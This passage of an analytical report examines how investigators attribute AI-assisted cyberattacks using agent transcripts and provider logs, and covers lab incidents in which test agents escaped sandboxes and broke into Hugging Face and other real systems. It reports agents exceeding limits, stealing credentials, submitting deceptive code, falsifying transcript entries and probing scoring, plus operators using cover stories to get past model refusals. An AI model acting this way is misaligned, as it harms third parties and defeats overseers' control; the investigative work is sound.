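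Gambit and OpenAI disagree about OpenAI's role in the intrusion. Gambit says the intruder turned to ChatGPT for help with moving through networks, choosing passwords for particular systems and estimating the risk of detection. OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts to break its usage policies. Both could be right if ChatGPT answered the innocent-looking questions and refused the rest. The intruder's copy of those exchanges should match OpenAI's log, and comparing them would show which account is more accurate.

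The published totals also changed over time:

| Measure | Early reports | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a month from December 2025 | December 2025 to mid-February 2026 |
| Victims | At least 10 bodies, one of them financial | Nine government agencies |
| Taxpayer data | 195 million records | 195 million identities |

ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026) gives the larger number of victims and counts one financial institution among the agencies. If that institution was not a government body, the ten victims were nine agencies and one other organisation. Live Science gives the longer period, drawing on a technical report that Gambit published in April, so Gambit may simply have found more activity. The figure of 195 million is higher than Mexico's population, so it can't be a count of living Mexicans. Valverde describes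 it as covering both individuals and organisations.

Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, which gave it a reason to want a dramatic case. That timing is no reason to think the transcripts are false, but the denials make independent confirmation more important. Both providers investigated and banned accounts, which supports Gambit's description of who was using which tools, but not its list of victims.

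### Exposed servers and the counting of victims

Other intruders have published their files by accident. CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise* describes an operator who had started a file-sharing program that comes with Python, which lets anyone who connects open a folder without a password. The operator had shared their entire home directory, where Claude Code and Codex keep their transcripts.

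The operator gave orders to a group of agents through Telegram. The agents carried out intrusions unattended and sent back passwords, the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and income from mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. CloudSEK's researchers worked only from a saved copy of the files. They ran none of the attacker's code and did not connect to the attacker's or the victims' systems. This avoided alerting the operator or accessing a victim's computer without permission, but it also meant they did not test whether the stolen passwords worked.

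The exposed server of the Bissa scanner, the tool whose Telegram alerts went to a single human user, had been active since at least September 2025 and held more than 13,000 files in over 150 directories. The opening line of iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* puts the number of compromised organisations at more than 900, but the body of the article refers to more than 900 successful exploits. Each exploit succeeds against one system, and a single company may run several vulnerable systems, so the number of organisations could be much lower. The exploit figure is safer to cite.

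The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes an October 2026 campaign in which an attacker called CyberXero gained access to 429 administration panels for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and took more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations. The number of victims could be given as 429 or four, depending on whether it counts every panel the attacker accessed or only the organisations known to have lost data.

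Transcripts can link each command to a target and a result. An investigator can then trace a system from the target list to a successful break-in and then to a copied file, and count how many systems reached each stage. Directory names and the agent's summaries allow only a rougher count.

Ransomware groups have used agents too. Besides conversations with Claude Code and Codex, researchers have recovered Cursor chats connected with the Aurora ransomware. Hyrax's *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs* (2026) summarises another investigation by Gambit, into intrusions at six or more organisations. Gambit suspects an affiliate of The Gentlemen, a group that supplies its ransomware to others who carry out the attacks. Even if the suspicion is correct, it does not identify the individual affiliate.

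### The Talos collection

Most of these investigations concern one intruder, but Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, covers many. The researchers collected prompt logs and other files left by Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and sorted the activity into three categories: using AI to write malicious software, to expand criminal operations, and to look for security flaws, often in the hope of a bounty.

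The individual cases show that a genuine transcript can contain false claims, which outside evidence can expose. In five sessions, an operator had an agent build a system that emailed large numbers of old addresses to find out which still worked. When the agent pointed out that the recipients had not signed up, the operator claimed that they were former users of his own website, and the agent accepted this. Cisco Talos rejected the claim because forum posts and blogs from 2009 to 2011 described the same site collecting people's address books and sending invitations to their contacts. The site's registration record also named a company that those posts had linked to the site. These public records brought the researchers closer to the operator's identity than the transcripts did.

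Another operator, a Turkish speaker, was mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, with as many as 582 connected at once. His server also contained AI sessions, but the recovered conversations were about administering servers. Nothing in them connected AI to the mining tools, so finding both on the same machine does not show that an agent built the mining system. In one prompt the operator proposed running several agents through Telegram, much as CloudSEK's operator did, but the researchers found no evidence that he ever set this up.

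Some of the people in the collection may have done nothing wrong. One workspace belonged to an apparently legitimate researcher and contained a list of the systems that a bounty programme allowed him to test. The evidence is mixed for another operator, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who left 64 sessions. He kept test spreadsheets and had a report with a security company's name on it, as a consultant would, but he also acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to his target and later tried passwords on it. The researchers concede that they often could not tell whether someone was working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model.

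Cisco Talos calls the collection a "significant corpus" but does not say how many files or people it includes, what period it covers, how the researchers searched for the files or how many they discarded. Its only stated criterion for choosing the published cases is that they cover the breadth of what the researchers found. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos says the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

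These gaps do little harm to the case studies, which each rely on their own files, but they matter for the general findings. Cisco Talos writes that attackers' use of AI is "exploding", but researchers could also be finding more files because they are searching more thoroughly. It also finds that safeguards gave little protection, since most of the people it studied talked their way past them. Someone whose model refused at the start may have given up, leaving only a few lines of text and no stolen data to attract a researcher's attention. Measuring how often safeguards work would require including these failed attempts.

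### Known because someone was careless

The main cases with recovered files now look like this. VoidLink and the FortiGate campaign are included for comparison.

| Case | Agent records found | How investigators obtained them | Level of attribution reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OALABS Research | More than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions | The owner of a hijacked server copied the intruder's directory | Person, with good but unconfirmed evidence |
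| Mexican government | 34 sessions | Gambit found them publicly available online | Account; no person named |
| CloudSEK | Files from the operator's home directory | Exposed directory | Machine |
| Bissa scanner | Claude Code material among more than 13,000 files | Exposed server | Machine, plus a Telegram username |
| Cisco Talos | Prompt logs, transcripts and instruction files from many operators | Operators exposed them by mistake | Mostly the operator's language; in one case a company |
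| VoidLink | Planning and instruction files | Exposed directory | Tool and machine |
| FortiGate campaign | Plans, notes and saved prompts | Exposed server | Tool and machine |

In every row of the table, investigators got the files because someone was careless. Most of the operators left a server open, and the OALABS intruder stored his transcripts on a machine whose owner could copy them. The table therefore has a selection bias, because an equally active intruder who ran an agent on a private laptop would not appear in it.

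A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intruders are careless and the other 900 are careful. One in five careless intruders exposes a server, compared with one in a hundred careful ones. Investigators then find 20 careless intruders and nine careful ones, so careless intruders make up 69 percent of the known cases but only 10 percent of all intruders.

Now suppose that half of the careless intruders also type something that identifies them, while only one in fifty of the careful ones does. About 35 percent of the intruders in known cases would then have identified themselves, compared with about 7 percent of all intruders. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the gap appears whenever intruders who leave servers open are also more likely to tell an agent who they are.

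The table therefore probably overstates how well transcripts identify people, yet only the OALABS case comes close to identifying a named individual. Low-skilled attackers may be overrepresented for the same reason, if people who need an agent to do most of the hacking are also worse at securing a server. These biases do not weaken the evidence against a particular suspect, such as the résumé that may belong to the man in Addis Ababa, because that evidence does not depend on how other intruders behave.

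Publication filters the evidence further, because security companies choose which investigations to write about, and a transcript full of incriminating prompts makes a better report than a folder with a few routine commands.

The missing cases may still have left records. An attacker who runs a model on his own hardware leaves no log with a model provider, but the agent is a separate program and can still save its sessions to disk. flyingpenguin's claim that such an attacker "leaves nothing" is therefore too broad. Cisco Talos recovered configuration files, conversations, reports and an operational diary from a Spanish-speaking attacker who had switched to an uncensored model after the first one refused to help.

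## Records held by AI companies

Even if an intruder never exposes a server, the company whose model he used may have a record that he can't delete by wiping his own disk. Providers use these records to ban accounts and, increasingly, to say publicly who was behind them. The records are strong evidence of what an account did but weaker evidence of who was using it. Outsiders can seldom inspect them.

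### What a seized disk cannot show

A seized laptop may hold full transcripts and sometimes an account identifier. The provider may also have an email address, a phone number, payment details and the network address each request came from. Investigators can compare these with other evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups that security companies were already tracking. In at least one case, the email address registered to an account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Unless someone else had taken over the mailbox, the shared address links the account to the phishing much more firmly than a similarity in methods would.

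The provider can also connect accounts that would look unrelated to someone examining a single machine. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. It also describes a group in Russia, probably freelancers, who used one of their nine accounts to develop software for a swarm of attack drones and the other eight only for ordinary work. An investigator who seized a laptop logged in to one of those eight accounts might have found nothing about weapons.

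Some links between accounts are weak. Anthropic noticed that two Chinese surveillance operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's network address behind its own. Many unrelated users can share an exit point, so this suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

Providers also run classifiers, programs that scan requests for signs of prohibited use. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application on altering the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. A transcript on one scientist's computer might have shown the blocked request, but it would not have shown the platform's other customers.

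A log helps only if someone examines it. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims about the Mexican intrusions. By then, the agent had already run its commands.

### Where the provider's view ends

Anthropic can't see a user's machine, so it could only infer that a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic had done most of its planning offline. It based this inference on the operator's reuse of finished templates and standing instructions.

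Attackers also divide their work among models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had also flagged, so each company probably saw only part of that actor's work.

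This division can hide the most incriminating requests. The developer of the life scientists' platform built a fallback that sent more permissive models the biology prompts Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Anthropic's log would therefore make the platform's work look more innocent than it was. A clean log from one provider is weak evidence that a user made no worse requests to another.

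Resellers hide their customers' identities from AI companies. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account with a randomly generated email address. The account belonged to a reseller that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The application described the laboratory, but a customer who asked for ordinary code would have left no such clue.

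If the maker of a legitimate coding tool calls the model under its own account, the model provider sees the maker as its customer, and an investigator has to ask the maker who the user was. Some business customers also have a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which the provider does not keep the content of their requests.

The name of the model can mislead an investigator about which company to ask for records. Anthropic says Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, using a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If so, a customer's files might name Kimi while the matching log is at Anthropic. The two companies are competitors, which is a reason to want independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim.

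A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. A transcript from one of those customers might name Claude even though Anthropic has no record of the session. Someone who compared the transcript with Anthropic's records could wrongly suspect that the customer had forged it.

### The 2025 disclosures and their critics

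Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts but named no person, group or country. The report includes an instruction file, ransom notes and summaries of the agent's work, all labelled as simulated. The instruction file, CLAUDE.md, includes a cover story about authorised security testing and a request to communicate in Russian.

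These simulations show what kind of material Anthropic had, but nobody can check their wording or dates against another source. Publishing the real ransom notes would have exposed the victims, so there was a good reason not to. Anthropic shared technical indicators only with key partners. The lack of public evidence mattered less here because Anthropic did not say who the criminal was.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed an espionage campaign run through Claude Code to a Chinese state-sponsored group, with high confidence. The full report of the same title describes each phase of the campaign but gives no grounds for this attribution and includes no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that these indicators, such as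 the attacker's tools or computers, let other organisations check whether the same campaign hit them.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the grounds in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The left-hand column below lists them.

| Reason given | What it could support | What an outsider would need to check it |
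|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups | A link to a known group | The network addresses and details of the earlier cases |
| The targets suited China's Ministry of State Security | A motive | The list of targets |
| The group mostly worked from 9:00 to 18:00 and took weekends off | A regular workplace in a particular time zone | The timestamps of typed prompts |
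| Activity stopped during a Chinese holiday | A workplace that follows the Chinese calendar | The name of the holiday and the activity around it |

The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence if few other people had access to the same servers. If the working hours are in Beijing time, they fit an office in Taipei, Singapore or Perth equally well. A holiday that only mainland China observes would narrow down the location, but CyberScoop does not name the holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence, so Anthropic's high confidence may be justified, but the public cannot check whether it is.

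Readers also had no data to check the technical claims against. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary's description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who objected that defenders had not received even an "attribution hint". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures.

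Publishing indicators, such as a list of addresses, would have answered only some of these objections. Possible victims could have searched their own logs for the addresses, and other security companies could have tested the claimed overlap with Chinese groups. But they could not have confirmed the operators' working hours, which come from Anthropic's logs, or established who employed the operators.

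Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Companies often withhold indicators because publishing one warns the attacker to change it. Private sharing lets some outsiders check the findings, but the public benefits only if one of them reports the result.

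Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned whether the story fitted an ordinary espionage group. She argued that Chinese state hackers have private models and would expect an American provider to detect them, so perhaps they wanted to be seen. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites a statement by China's foreign ministry that the country does not support hacking. Anthropic's later cases weaken Saade's argument because they include many apparently state-linked Claude users who tried to hide. However, the evidence linking those users to states also comes largely from Anthropic's own records.

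### Counting accounts as attackers

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations. About 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

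The study does not attribute any attack to a named person, and its data are anonymised. Outsiders can explore the results in an interactive tool, but they can't check whether the researchers classified a conversation correctly. The researchers chose accounts they had enough detail about, so the sample may not represent all banned accounts, let alone all attackers.

Guru and colleagues use 832 as the number of both accounts and "actors". By that method, the person in Bangladesh with 29 accounts would count as 29 actors if all the accounts were in the sample, and the reseller with more than a dozen customers would count as one. The percentages therefore describe accounts and may be quite different for people.

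The researchers also gave each account a risk score, based partly on Anthropic's classifiers and internal intelligence. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one system to another inside a victim's network (lateral movement). The other attackers may have done this by hand or with another company's model, which Anthropic's logs would not record.

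### More to check in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes more material that outsiders can use, such as domain names, network addresses and social media accounts. The support for its attributions varies widely:

| Operation | Anthropic's attribution | Published support | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against Ukrainian and other European targets | Consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-linked group | An operator's online name, the targets and the malware | Microsoft described the same delivery method in July 2026 |
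| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Russian state-directed | The station and associated outlets | All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, independently confirmed the people's identities |
| Articles for Russian state media | High confidence that the content reached state outlets | Published posts that match Claude's output | The posts, but not Claude's output |
| Espionage from Changsha, China | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | Their field of study, an internship and a job application | Very little without names |
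| Recruitment of informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Low confidence that a contractor worked for Chinese state security | Use of Chinese, and aims that match state priorities | Very little |

The state-media case shows how a provider can compare its log with published material. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched text from Claude exactly. If the log entry is older than the post, the text probably reached the outlet from that account. If it is newer, the user may have pasted a published article into Claude. Only Anthropic can check which came first, because outsiders can see when the post appeared but not when Claude wrote the text.

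Anthropic's confidence can also vary within a single case, depending on what it is attributing. For an operation that monitored Chinese dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor but only medium confidence that the actor was a government contractor. This makes sense because a provider can link accounts using its own data, but it usually has to infer a sponsor from what the user writes.

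Users can still reveal who they are in what they write. Three Iranian operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to access Claude, then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Users can lie to a model about their employer, so these statements needed corroboration, which Anthropic found in branded documents and public sources about the people involved.

Anthropic says it left the countries and research institutions out of its biological cases because the people involved are working scientists, it does not claim they intended harm, and naming them could put them at risk. That is reasonable when the evidence shows only that research could be misused, but it means outsiders can verify almost nothing.

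OpenAI's reports also mix public and private evidence. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, whose users invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The report includes an AI-edited picture that a likely inauthentic account had posted on X, so anyone can look for the post.

The users also asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep the operation secret. Staff may exaggerate their success in these reports, but they have little reason to report a made-up operation to their own managers, so the reports are probably better evidence than the picture. However, readers depend on OpenAI's account of what the reports said.

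### When the account holder is a victim

In August 2026 Anthropic began signing some users out of Claude because someone had stolen their login sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* explains how the theft worked. When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps the user signed in. Infostealers, malware that collects passwords and similar data, copied these cookies. A thief who presents a copied cookie looks like a user who has already logged in, so the website doesn't ask for a password or a two-factor code.

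Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* reports that the security team Unit 42 traced hijacked accounts to "transfer stations", services that pool stolen logins and resell access. The person who stole a login and the person typing prompts into the account can therefore be strangers.

Suppose an infostealer copies the session of a translator in Lyon. A transfer station loads the cookie onto its server, and one of its customers uses Claude to write a phishing kit. Every entry in Anthropic's log can be accurate and still describe a different person:

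| Item in the provider's records | Whom it leads to |
|---|---|
| Account and email address | The translator |
| Payment card | The translator |
| Session | The translator, who opened it, and anyone with a copy |
| Network address | The transfer station |
| Prompts | The transfer station's customer |

When an account has been stolen, an investigator who asks only for the account holder's name will get the victim's. Warning signs of theft would include a new network address, a sudden change of language or subject, and use from two distant places at the same time. A careful thief can hide some of these signs. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let programs use an account. He rotated the keys so that his requests blended in with those of their owners.

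The translator's computer can help clear her. If she uses Claude Code, its prompt history should contain her own requests and none about phishing, since the customer typed those elsewhere. The infostealer may also still be on the computer. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a victim's computer may have been infected for some time. Neither finding proves her innocence, because a guilty person can delete a prompt history and can also have malware.

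A leaked collection of stolen logins would be more independent evidence. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026, with data from 5,871 infected machines. It contained 561 Anthropic login tokens from 404 machines, and 164 of them had not yet expired. If the translator's token was among those 164 and the phishing session took place a few days later, a stranger could plausibly have used her account, though the collection would not show that anyone did.

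Account holders may notice the theft themselves. Notebookcheck points out that one sign of an intruder is a usage limit that refills and then drains while the owner is not using Claude. Anthropic refunded unauthorised charges, so it could evidently distinguish at least some victims from the people misusing their accounts. Paubox's *Infostealer malware lets hackers hijack Claude user accounts* notes that the company has not disclosed how many accounts were affected or what the intruder did with them. It is therefore impossible to say how often an account in a misuse report belonged to a victim. As with the stolen installation in the OALABS case, an investigator has to establish who sent each prompt.

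### Models that run without a provider

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download. When a user runs one on their own hardware, investigators have only whatever the agent saved on that machine, which they must first find.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for others receives every request its users send and may log them. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher who had used Claude to develop software for planning attacks on air defences and had connected that software to a model on his own internal network. Anthropic could see how he built the connection, but not what he later asked the other model.

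An AI company may have no record of how a system built with its model is later used. For example, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can generate a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not affect the platform because it runs on local models. Anthropic's records therefore cover the platform's design, while any record of whose numbers the intelligence service looked up is presumably on the service's own computers.

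## Agent logs in the investigation of laboratory incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker directed the intrusion, so it is not a case of misuse, but it is still a good test of agent records. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held records of the intrusion, and the source of the attack is now public, so it is possible to judge how far each set of records would have led on its own.

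OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on them escaped their sandbox and exchanged tips on an improvised message board. They also searched the internet for anything that might help them pass, which led them to Hugging Face.

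### Who knew what, and when

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 to 13 | Agents find leaked Hugging Face logins, use them and run code on the company's servers. Hugging Face cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 | An alert tells OpenAI of unusual activity in its research network |
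| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies find that their investigations overlap |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, when such work would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, even from an investigator. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It concluded that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but did not yet know which model the system used, or even whether that model was commercial or open-weight.

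OpenAI had the agents' transcripts all along, but nobody there had connected them with the intrusion. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, the server from which the agents could install software. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents were communicating with each other. Each group had only some of this information, and the test resumed on 7 July.

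When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. According to the technical report, the alert on 19 July was set off by a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI's staff might have taken much longer to investigate.

Three matches then linked the two investigations. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone's account at an outside company, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. In its own account, OpenAI more cautiously treats the matching credentials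 as a sign of a possible connection. That caution seems right, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where another attacker could also have found them.

Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The hostname is the strongest of the three matches because it belongs to a server inside OpenAI, which an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use. Without the other two matches, it would still have been ambiguous, because OpenAI could have been another victim.

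The stolen credentials happened to serve much the same purpose as the planted signal that Chocron and colleagues propose. But OpenAI came across the credentials while investigating something else, a week after the intrusion had ended.

### What the recovered logs could show

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from a sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents had taken over a Modal customer's application there and used it to launch their attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of how it reconstructed the agents' actions. The company translated the log entries into the commands the agents had run, deciphered most of the encrypted material with GLM-5.2, and matched the results with logs from its own platform. The reconstruction contains about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280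 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's own logs were important because the agents controlled the sandbox, so the sandbox logs alone would have been open to doubt.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the total does not measure damage. It also undercounts what the agents did, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs and, according to OpenAI, agents also reached Hugging Face by routes that bypassed the Modal sandbox.

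The commands also provide some evidence of intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that whenever the agent made a destructive call to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the action. This is good evidence of caution, but only for that kind of command. OpenAI's report describes agents modifying a private code repository and starting new programs with high privileges on connected clusters.

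None of this identified who was responsible, because the obvious trails led to other victims. The sandbox led to Modal's customer, the logins led to Hugging Face users whose credentials had leaked, and the storage account led to another user who had exposed a credential. A log of executed commands does not necessarily show which model issued them, and these agents' models were running at OpenAI.

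OpenAI's records supplied the missing levels of attribution. The attack came from OpenAI's own models. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest. No person ordered the attack, as the prompts gave the agents ExploitGym tasks and told them to use only the specified flaw. In Gruber and Hilgert's classification, the attack would mostly count as started by the agents themselves. Hugging Face could not have established this from its own evidence, because its logs would have looked much the same if an OpenAI employee had ordered the attack.

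Finding the source of the intrusion doesn't settle who should be held responsible for it. Schneier asks why OpenAI is not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the case with the Morris worm, an experiment that also escaped from a laboratory.

The two sets of records also led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI initially said the same. Investigators who later had access to the agents' reasoning concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents could already work out their flags, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Both aims would lead an agent to look for the same private files, so it was hard to tell from the commands alone which one it had.

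### Six days at OpenAI

Those investigators came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's summary, which relied on command logs, refers to "the agent" in the singular.

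The researchers had two main sources, both from OpenAI: about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

For the researchers' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection was bound to make the attack look more central to the agents' activity than it was. After the researchers pointed out gaps in a draft of their report, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. It selected these with a single search for traces of the message board. That rule is easier to assess because it does not depend on what OpenAI considered part of the attack, but it could still miss agents that never accessed the main board.

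To test how complete the transcripts were, METR drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The researchers concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. The second figure is lower because most transcripts had small gaps, partly from resets of the agents' sandboxes.

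The test is sensible, and investigators could use it in other cases where two records overlap. With 100 messages, a result of about 90 percent has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The test also can't detect messages that were missing from the board. OpenAI made its copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the board. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have changed much, but could not rule it out.

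The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the individual actions. The researchers estimated those times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates are adequate for showing that activity peaked on 11 July, but they would be unreliable evidence that one particular command came seconds before another. METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

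Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, all of these entries were small and obvious tests, though it might have missed subtler cases.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One write-up did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to a Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description.

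GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis. Using a model from another company would have removed this conflict of interest, but probably not the ordinary errors. Findings based on simple counts or on passages the researchers read themselves deserve more confidence than explanations of why the agents behaved as they did.

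### Anthropic searches its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, Claude was supposed to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computer. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the test environment had been misconfigured, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, again without the involvement of a human attacker.

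The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published. Unlike Hugging Face, which had detected its intruder without help, neither had noticed the intrusion. They learned of it only because Anthropic, which ran the agent, went back and read the agent's records.

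Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, which had not yet properly begun.

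Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but finding the four incidents again was a fairly easy test of the search, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

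Anthropic also changed its interpretation of transcripts it had already read. In July it said that Claude had attacked real systems because the model believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

The main evidence for the new interpretation came from experiments with Claude Mythos 5. During its test, the model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of them as signs of a real system. In the original transcript, the model had clearly treated only about 1 percent that way in its reasoning.

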